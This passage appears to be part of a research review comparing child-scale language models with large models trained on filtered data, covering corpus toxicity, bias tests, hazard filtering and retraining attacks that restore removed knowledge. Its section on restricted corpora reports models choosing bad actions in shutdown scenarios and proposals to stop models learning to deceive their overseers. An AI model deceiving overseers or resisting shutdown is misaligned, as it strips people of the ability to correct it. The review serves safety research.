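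Gunasekar and colleagues went further. A search for 13-word matches found only four, all of them coincidental. They then compared the structure and meaning of the code, removed up to 354,000 exercises that resembled a HumanEval problem, and retrained phi-1 on the rest. After the heaviest pruning, the scores were:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
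| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

(StarCoder does better here than its 34% because these runs gave it a helpful prompt.)

"Textbooks Are All You Need" concludes that contamination does not explain phi-1's success, because the retrained model still beats StarCoder overall. That seems right about copying. But the original phi-1's whole lead comes from problems that resemble its exercises, and removing the similar exercises eliminates about half of that lead. On the other 48 problems, both versions score slightly below StarCoder, though each problem is worth about two percentage points. With lighter pruning, the retrained model scored three or four points above StarCoder on the dissimilar problems.

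For the other defence, a separate team with no access to the exercises wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to separate the models. phi-1's HumanEval score therefore probably overstates its ability. Matching a model twelve times its size is still a good result for designed text.

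### SYNTH

SYNTH extends the method from one subject to many. It starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as essential. The source passages total about 80 million tokens, or 60 million words, which would fit within BabyLM's limit, but the finished corpus is about a thousand times longer.

*SYNTH* (2025) describes a corpus written by small models, which Pleias fine-tuned on sample questions and answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One model reads a passage and writes questions about it, varying the difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking. Another is given the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes out reasoning that ends in the answer. Pleias calls this "backreasoning" because the model has the information but reasons as if it did not. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer,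 so that models trained on the corpus don't learn to answer everything confidently. For arithmetic, the pipeline takes about 3,000 problems, changes the numbers at random and recalculates the answers.

The smallest model trained on SYNTH is Monad, with 56 million parameters. It answers simple requests in consistent English without separate instruction tuning, which no BabyLM entry has been shown to do. However, Pleias' *Monad* page reports only about 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing gives 25%, and 8% on GSM8K. The GSM8K score is far below TinyGSM's 53%, but Monad is less than half the size of the smallest TinyGSM model, covers many more subjects and has no interpreter to do its arithmetic.

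A Pleias model with about 600 million parameters, trained on SYNTH, averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests. That was 4.7 points below Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. Pleias also trained the same design on Wikipedia and on educational documents. After brief instruction tuning, those models averaged 26.1% and 25.1%, close to guessing. This comparison may understate what models can learn from ordinary text. In the NanoGPT Slowrun, models trained on only 2 billion tokens of web pages got about half the questions right on ARC-Easy, one of the 22 tests. The near-chance averages may be partly due to trouble answering in the required form, which models learn throughout training on SYNTH.

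The reasoning traces helped with some abilities more than others. Retraining the 600-million-parameter model without them lowered its score on nuclear engineering questions from 45% to 35% and on a truthfulness test from 43% to 34%. Recall of facts hardly changed. Each version had only one run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Sums on a child-sized corpus

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to reason from no more words than a child encounters comes from arithmetic. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. Even if every problem had filled the model's 1,280-token window, the corpus would have contained only 115 million tokens, many of them single syllables or digits.

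The solutions follow GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right. To add 47 and 38, the model adds the tens to get 7 and then the units to get 15. It corrects the 7 to an 8 and writes the 5 after it to get 85. GPT-2 also writes from left to right. The model solved more than 80% of new problems with numbers of up to three digits. The training set contained under 5% of all the problems the model could have been asked, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers.

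Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, used even less text, about 20 million tokens of Wikipedia followed by 31 million tokens of sums with every step written out. The results show how narrow the skill is:

| Problems | After 30,000 steps of arithmetic | After 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to three digits | 93.4% | 99.2% |
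| Division by one digit | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| Addition, four digits | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model lost the ability to divide because the training program reached the end of its file and restarted from the first lessons, which contained only addition and subtraction. In multiplication, the model usually got the partial products right but made mistakes adding them. For 983 × 43, it produced six correct partial products but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The written method added all the partial products in one step, and Kasliwal suggests adding two numbers at a time. The model failed completely on four-digit numbers, perhaps partly because the tokenizer splits them differently from shorter ones.

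Kasliwal concludes that a model needs to learn ordinary language before arithmetic, since models with almost no Wikipedia training never scored above 2%. But those models trained on arithmetic for only 5,000 steps, and Lumbantobing and Situngkir's model succeeded without any earlier training. That model's lessons were written in full sentences, so it could learn language and arithmetic together. Kasliwal also ran each experiment only once.

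A third project found that written steps helped small models much more with gaps in their training range than with problems outside it. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models with about a million parameters to find the most deeply nested part of a string of brackets. Some models answered directly, and others first wrote out steps that stripped away irrelevant brackets. On depths left out of the middle of the training range, the written steps raised accuracy from 80.5% to 98.0%. On strings deeper than any in training, they raised it only from 50.9% to 66.7%, and on shallower strings, which need more steps, they lowered it from 39.6% to 21.6%. Replacing the steps with dots ruined the results, so the models were using what they wrote.

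### Why facts take more text than procedures

A model that knows the hundred single-digit sums and how to carry can do all 810,000 additions of one three-digit number to another. Facts about the world can rarely be derived from a few rules in this way. Knowing the capital of France doesn't help a model work out the capital of Mongolia, so it has to store each one separately.

Even in arithmetic, a model seems to learn the procedure before it can do each step reliably. Lumbantobing and Situngkir found that their model followed the right sequence of steps while still getting many single-digit sums wrong. Its accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60% as those errors became rarer.

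A model's size limits how many facts it can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used artificial facts to measure this limit and found it was about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, Monad could store 112 million bits, or 14 megabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, but that estimate is for memorising random strings. By the 2-bit estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

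The tighter limit for a small corpus is repetition. A model usually needs to meet a fact many times before it can recall it, and rewording the fact helps more than repeating the same sentence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take a trillion-parameter model 100 passes. Suppose that a fact takes 20 words to state and needs 100 different statements:

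20 words × 100 statements = 2,000 words per fact

100 million words ÷ 2,000 = 50,000 facts

That would use up the whole corpus. Ten passes over the text would provide more training data, but with less variety. SYNTH instead generates many different exercises from every passage, which is the main reason 60 million words of articles become 41 billion words of training text.

Even so, SYNTH's models have little factual knowledge beyond those articles. Pleias asked its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses only about a billion at a time, to describe 500 subjects from the corpus and 600 from other Wikipedia articles. It declined to answer about 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for the first group and 62% for the second. OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on about 5 trillion tokens, declined only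 7% of the second group, and 81% of its checkable claims about those subjects were correct.

### Looking facts up

A model could instead look up information it hasn't learned. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters that were built for this and include literal quotations from the passages in their answers. SYNTH also includes exercises with up to ten passages.

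Retrieval can supply a date or a name, but the model still has to interpret the passage and relate it to the question. This takes vocabulary and common sense, which models trained on child-scale corpora lack. Monad scored only 8% on HotPotQA, which requires combining information from several sources. *Nautile-370M* (2026), by contrast, describes a model that learned broad knowledge from about 350 billion tokens of educational web pages before training on SYNTH for reasoning.

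Models also have to be taught to use tools. Pleias' 600-million-parameter model never called a tool until the company trained it further on examples of tool use. It then scored 53.1% on a standard test, compared with 49.2% for a Google model built for the task. The examples totaled 578 million tokens, roughly three or four times the number of words a child encounters by early adolescence.

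## Toxicity and bias in child-scale corpora and the models trained on them

The first BabyLM corpus contained toxic language, even though it was meant to resemble a child's input. Trhlik and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on it, one for toxic language in general and one for hate speech. They ran the same classifiers on their reconstruction of BERT's corpus, which consists of Wikipedia articles and free online books.

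| Corpus | Toxic sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, 2023 | 3.12% | 0.55% |
| BERT, reconstructed | 0.95% | 0.34% |

The BabyLM corpus had more than three times the rate of toxic sentences found in BERT's corpus, but only 1.6 times the rate of hate speech. BERT's corpus is over 20 times larger, so it still contains far more toxic sentences in total. 100 million words of BabyLM text contain roughly 200,000 toxic sentences, assuming the average sentence length of about 16 words that Trhlik and colleagues measured.

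### Likely sources and classifier errors

The audit has no breakdown by source, but film subtitles seem the most likely source of the toxic sentences. They were the largest part of the corpus, and Warstadt and colleagues mention no cleaning of them beyond removing duplicates. The toxic sentences printed in the audit sound like conversation, so they could also come from the recordings of British adults. Old books may have contributed too. The organisers kept English books from Project Gutenberg if the author was born after 1850, which allows adult novels from a time when racial slurs were common in print.

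Some of the difference between the corpora may come from the classifiers, because speech is blunter than an encyclopedia, and a classifier that reacts to rude words will flag friendly banter and miss politely worded prejudice. Trhlik and colleagues therefore read 200 flagged BabyLM sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language, so false alarms probably don't explain the high rate. But the researchers checked only flagged sentences, so they can't say how many toxic ones the classifiers missed, and they report no similar check of BERT's corpus.

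The label is also broad. One of the three examples in the audit is a mild remark about people who don't want to look like morons, and another contains a racial slur. The two classifiers often disagreed. About half of the sentences marked as hate speech were not marked as toxic. Either classifier flagged 3.39% of sentences, 0.27 points more than the toxicity classifier alone.

### Better models show more bias

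Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which work much like BLiMP. Each item pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that goes against it, such as "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift" (an invented pair). The score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so a model with no overall preference scores 50.

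Across nine BabyLM models, the average bias score rose with the average score on grammar and world knowledge (r = 0.83). Across 16 standard models, the correlation was 0.75. Because there are so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.4 to 0.96 for the BabyLM models and from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the standard models. The data show that both correlations are positive but not which is stronger.

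A model can't associate nurses with women until it has learned something about the word "nurse", and some of the BabyLM models had learned too few words to show much bias. A score near 50 from a weak model is therefore poor evidence that its training text was fair.

### Changing the corpus to reduce bias

Trhlik and colleagues also changed the corpus, focusing on gender and toxicity, and retrained a small BERT-style model on each version. One run took just over 30 hours of processor time, compared with 500 hours for BERT. Words for men and boys are twice as common in the BabyLM corpus as words for women and girls, a larger imbalance than in BERT's training corpus.

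| Change to the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence | Clearly lower | Lower at first, then close to the original |
| Add the same number of duplicate sentences | Slightly lower | Similar drop |
| Delete toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Delete the same number of non-toxic sentences | Smaller reduction, if any | Slightly lower |
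| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Have a model swap references to gender and race at random | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly higher |

The second and fourth rows are controls, which make it unlikely that bias fell merely because the corpus grew or shrank. Deleting toxic text seems to have reduced bias directly and to have lowered performance slightly because less text remained. Adding gender-swapped copies makes the corpus 59% larger, which would push a full 100-million-word corpus well over BabyLM's limit.

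Rewriting helped much less than deletion, even though both remove the offensive wording. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have introduced its own style and biases into the corpus. Rewriting may also have removed only the swear words and left the prejudice, since Llama was prompted to preserve the meaning.

The gender-balancing experiment gave consistent results across four random seeds, but the paper describes no such repeats for toxicity removal. Scores on tests like StereoSet are only loosely related to bias in practical tasks, and BabyLM models lack the language ability for more realistic tests. None of these experiments measured whether a model trained on the cleaned text would write fewer insults.

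### The detoxified corpus

Choshen and colleagues say they released a detoxified corpus in 2026 because of the audit and because BabyLM models had produced toxic replies and hate speech in conversations with a larger teacher model. For the toxic outputs, they cite the ContingentChat paper by Salhan and colleagues, but the bad behaviour it describes is mostly repetition and incoherence. Suchir Salhan is also one of the 2026 organisers, so Choshen and colleagues may know of outputs that the paper left out.

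The audit covered the 2023 corpus, but the detoxified version is based on the corpus used in 2024 and 2025. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers had by then dropped ordinary Wikipedia, added many more transcripts of talk with children, and replaced the Gutenberg books with 1,000 popular ones catalogued as suitable for children. The toxicity rate before the 2026 cleaning was therefore probably below 3.12%, although subtitles still made up a fifth of the text.

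The organisers say they followed Trhlik and colleagues' procedure, which could mean either deleting toxic sentences or having Llama rewrite them, and deletion worked much better. Either way, the cleaning relies on classifiers, since one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three years of full-time work to read 100 million words.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models trained on the old and new corpora. The closest is *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026), which compares the new corpus with text from Britannica. A model with 58 million parameters scored 7 points higher on BLiMP but 22 points lower on entity tracking when trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM text rather than on Britannica. So the cleaned corpus still teaches grammar well, but neither test measures bias or toxicity.

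### KidLM

Starting from text written for children should avoid much of this cleaning. For *KidLM*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) collected 50 million words from 21 sources, mostly children's news and magazine sites whose editors review what they publish. The corpus is child-sized, but the model's total training data is not, because they used the articles to continue training RoBERTa, which had already been trained on a far larger general corpus.

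The model has two versions. KidLM hides 15% of words at random during training, as RoBERTa does. KidLM+ hides 15% of very common words such as "the", 20% of other easy words and 25% of the rest, so more of its training goes to predicting words distinctive of children's articles.

To test for stereotypes, Nayeem and Rafiei had each model complete the question "why are [group] so ..." for 151 social groups. Classifiers scored the completions from 0 to 100, giving higher scores to more positive and less toxic words.

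| Model | Positive sentiment | Freedom from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 19.9 | 53.8 |
| KidLM | 27.7 | 65.3 |
| KidLM+ | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| Auto-Debias, a model trained to reduce bias | 40.1 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 61.3 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the children's text, which raised the toxicity score (higher is less toxic) by 11.5 points, while the new masking method added 1.4. Masking had the larger effect on sentiment, adding 35 points to that score compared with 8 from the text.

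A higher sentiment score does not make a model safer or more accurate. When Nayeem and Rafiei hid the word "bloodshed" in a sentence about observers who had failed to stop it, KidLM+ predicted "villagers", "goats" and "fun", none of which keeps the meaning.

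## Filtered large models and the safety comparison

Developers of large models usually start with trillions of words and remove the text they don't want, which is called data filtering. The resulting model keeps most of its general ability, so its safety depends on how well the filter works and whether the model can regain the missing knowledge later.

### How a filter works and where it fails

A developer first decides what to remove, such as text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A program then checks each document against a list of words, or a classifier scores how likely the document is to be hazardous. The developer removes everything above a chosen score and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Training from scratch is expensive, but removing knowledge from a trained model has proved very difficult.

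Every filter misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million are hazardous, and that a classifier is right about 94% of the documents of each kind:

| Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hazardous | 940 | 60 |
| 999,000 harmless | 59,940 | 939,060 |

The filter misses 60 hazardous documents, and fewer than 2% of the documents it removes are hazardous. A stricter threshold would catch more of the 60 but remove even more harmless text.

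This classifier would look much better on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents it catches with the share of its removals that are correct, would be 0.94. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report the same score for the classifier they used at Anthropic, which they tested on documents a language model wrote for the purpose.

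### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, or about 4,000 times a child's 100 million words. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the main corpus.
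2. A classifier read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the corpus.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For one version of the model, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For another, they used the classifier only in the last part of training, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed.

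To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

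The filtered models scored at chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a later training stage that disrupts how a model processes hazardous topics. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading or subjects other than biology.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, which is more than twice as many words as a whole child-scale corpus. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best alternatives. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

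O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this much training in absolute terms. They expect an attacker would find it harder to collect suitable text than to do the training, since the WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when the prompt supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstracts that contained the answers. The filtered models did well because they could still read a scientific passage. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and information supplied in the prompt.

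These models had no instruction tuning and were weaker than others of their size. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a dangerous project would require.

### Anthropic's study and token-level filtering

Chen and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part above chance:

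(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, code and prose. But the unfiltered model did so poorly on the filtered subject that the test could not show a large effect. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether later training would restore knowledge of that subject.

The filter comparison suggests that a high F1 score on test documents doesn't guarantee that a filter will work on real data. A larger model, prompted to act as a classifier, had an F1 score of 0.96 on the artificial test documents. But when it was added as a second check on the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data answered the hazardous questions slightly more accurately than the unfiltered model, probably because real web pages differed too much from the test documents.

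*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters parts of documents instead of whole ones. An article on indoor farming might mention an outbreak of food poisoning in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can target that sentence. In one version, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank replaces them.

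The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

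The advantage grew with model size, so filtering made the least difference to the smallest models. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the 61-million-parameter model would have trained on about 1.2 billion tokens, which is close to BabyLM's limit on exposure. Rathi and Radford could not use the medical exams to evaluate their smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for filtering to show an effect.

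Token filters also depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter considerably less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate, but it lowered performance in every subject.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

AI companies rarely publish details of their filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on Deep Ignorance, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

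In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare comparison with and without filtering. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

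| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Training had raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by fewer than 10. The released model is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

Part of the reason may be that Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model probably kept what K3 learned in its original pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related text and exercises but kept general programming tasks. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a filter that keeps programming tasks can't remove much hacking ability. Medicine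 and biology depend more on particular facts, which are easier to remove.

Moonshot's aim was also modest. Maier reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing an open model with more hacking ability than closed models already offered. Moonshot argues that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code for flaws.

### When removing bad text backfires

Filtering out offensive language has had mixed results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They then added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Afterwards they tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity.

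The scores below rate the toxicity of what the models wrote from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic text made the untreated model worse but improved the treated models. Li and colleagues found that the toxic text gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to suppress without affecting anything else. Strong steering noticeably worsened the model's general text prediction, but weak steering did very little damage.

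The result applies to developers who can adjust a model after pretraining and control how people use it. The experiment also used a lot of toxic text. Ten percent of such a corpus is roughly 2 billion tokens, or 15 times all the words a child encounters, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a few abusive lines would help in a child-scale corpus.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem and tried to solve it with better text. They scored web pages for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had instruction tuning that included refusals, followed by fine-tuning on school arithmetic. Before the arithmetic, nearly all harmful requests failed. Afterwards, the models differed widely:

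| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten versions of less safe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Tagging unsafe passages during pretraining and steering the model away from text that would call for the tag reduced the rate to about 8%.

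Maini and colleagues compare their method to raising a child in a protected setting, where the child learns about violence or injustice from adults who explain it. For example, they had a language model turn a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child. The comparison applies only to the content of the text, since the rewritten pages alone came to 100 billion tokens, or about 750 times the number of words a child encounters.

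The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is fairly weak evidence that keeping harmful text out of training makes a model less safe. Keeping only the safest pages also changes which subjects the model learns about, which could have affected the result. O'Brien and colleagues also tested variants of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

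They suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies. A model needs precise facts from a few documents to answer a question about a virus, but it needs no special knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request.

Rathi and Radford's refusal tests fit this explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused almost as many ordinary questions as medical ones. A model that has never learned medical terms can probably recognise a medical question by its unfamiliarity. Insults are harder to recognise this way because most of their words also occur in harmless sentences.

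### Restricted corpora as a safety proposal

Several people have proposed restricting training text to keep AI systems from deceiving people or seeking power. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argues that a model would need information about how people train and monitor AI systems before it could reliably deceive them. A model could get much of this from the internet, but almost certainly not from a tiny or unrelated corpus. On this view, removing documents about AI research is an easy precaution that makes successful deception much harder.

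*On excluding dangerous information from training* adds that such restrictions could buy time for safety research. Groups that still wanted a dangerous ability might settle for narrower models, which would be less likely to pursue goals of their own. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* proposes having existing models find and revise passages that show deception or power-seeking, so that new models never learn these behaviours. According to *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, one reason to do this is that models trained on human text learn to imitate human behaviour, including prejudice and deceit.

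In *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, Variengien (2024) proposes training an AI system only on text in Sumerian, a language that died out thousands of years ago. This would be one layer of protection for a system meant to help in one narrow field of science, such as designing medicines, without being usable for anything else.

These proposals restrict the content or language of the training text, not its length. A child-scale corpus could meet some of their aims, since it is easy to assemble 100 million words that never mention machine learning. But it would not exclude deceit, because children's stories often include deceitful characters, such as cunning foxes and wicked stepmothers.

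In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about AI. To some of the unfiltered corpora, they added invented documents amounting to about 1% of the data. They then tested the models on two sets of questions, each offering a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in situations such as an approaching shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set. The researchers wrote no documents for the second set, which tested whether the effect carried over to other situations.

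| Pretraining text | Bad choices, familiar situations | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The unfiltered model chose good behaviour only slightly more often than the 50% expected from random answers. The questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant would act, which may differ from what the model would do over a long task.

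The differences partly survived further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on good examples. The model pretrained on bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with toxic text.

### Child-scale and filtered models compared

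None of these filtering studies ran the same safety tests on a child-scale model and a filtered large one. They compare filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, while BabyLM researchers have mostly measured language ability and, in a few cases, bias. A comparison therefore has to combine separate experiments, and much of the case for child-scale models is inference.

| | Child-scale models | Filtered large models |
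|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Inferred: very little, because they know little of anything | Measured: around chance on some tests of the removed subject |
| Offensive output | Partly measured: bias on sentence tests, with toxic replies reported in conversation | Measured: less than with toxic training text, but harder to reduce further |
| Recognising harmful requests | Inferred: poor, because they struggle with unfamiliar requests | Measured: better in one study and worse in another, depending on the filter |
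| Pursuing unwanted goals | Inferred: too weak to plan, with inclinations unknown | Measured only by multiple choice: fewer bad choices |
| Resistance to later training | Inferred: limited by the size of the model, not by any safeguard | Measured: lasted through about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology |
| Ease of inspecting the corpus | Calculated: over three years of full-time reading | Calculated: over 13,000 years for the 550 billion tokens of Deep Ignorance |

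The only clear advantage of child-scale models is that their training data is easier to inspect. A small team could read an entire child-scale corpus, including the passages that a classifier would miss. But reading the text can't reveal everything a model will learn from it. BabyLM's organisers knew exactly which sources they had used in 2023, and the toxicity audit still found a problem. Work on story models suggests that the internals of small models may also be easier to inspect, but nobody has shown that this makes the models safer.

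Filtered large models and child-scale models may score similarly on tests of hazardous knowledge, but for different reasons. A filtered model can do badly on a hazardous subject and well on others, whereas a child-scale model usually does badly on all of them. The child-scale model's low score is therefore not evidence that its training text was well chosen. The first BabyLM corpus contained ordinary Wikipedia articles that nobody had screened for hazards.

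A direct experiment would need at least four models: one trained on 100 million words of carefully chosen text, one trained on 100 million words of ordinary web text, and two large models, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. If the two small models were equally safe, their safety would come from their limited ability rather than the choice of text.

### Safe because they can do little

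The simplest argument that child-scale models are safe is that they can't do much harm. A model that loses track of a conversation after two turns can't guide someone through a laboratory procedure or carry out a deception. O'Brien and colleagues discuss this kind of argument as an "inability-based" safety case, in which a developer shows that a system lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. Such a case doesn't depend on the model having good goals or refusing every harmful request, however cleverly worded.

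The argument has some force for today's BabyLM models. They score close to chance on tests of basic world knowledge and are poor at learning from a prompt, so even a supplied passage may not help them much. But this protection depends on weaknesses that also make the models useless for most work, and that researchers are trying to fix.

Each common way of adding ability could also weaken the protection:

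- Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what a request asks, and the request may be harmful.
- Search supplies facts that the corpus left out. A child-scale model that learned to read well could presumably use hazardous passages, as the filtered models in Deep Ignorance did.
- Synthetic text can pass on hazardous knowledge from the larger model that wrote it, and checking billions of generated words is as hard as checking web pages.
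- Further training can add any subject at all, as the fine-tuning tests were designed to show.

Filtered large models face the same problem, and they start out more capable. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. Researchers have already shown that a filtered model can be useful without the removed knowledge, but nobody has shown this for a general-purpose child-scale model.

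A model's lack of knowledge can also cause harm directly. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common medical questions, some answers were fluent but false. One was that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A child-scale chatbot could give a worried user a similar false answer, even though it has no hazardous knowledge to reveal.

### When a weak model is the better choice

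For a fixed task with a limited set of answers, a narrow model is often safer and good enough. A program that sorts customer complaints into ten categories can only output one of the ten, so it can't insult anyone or give medical advice. Its developers can measure its errors on a sample of real complaints, which is much easier than testing a chatbot on everything a user might ask. They can also run it on their own computers, without sending private messages to another company.

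Rathi and Radford needed a model to mark medical tokens for their filter. They started with ModernBERT-large, a general language model with 395 million parameters, which had an F1 score of 0.81. A 65-million-parameter model that they trained on educational web pages scored 0.83. Their final version, which had 224 million parameters in each of two halves and was trained on a mixture of medical papers and educational pages, scored 0.89. Its training text was far from child-scale, but the model didn't need to chat or follow instructions.

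Narrow models still need to be checked for harmful uses of their one skill. A model that predicts the effects of molecules might help a chemist avoid a poison or find one, even if it can do little else.
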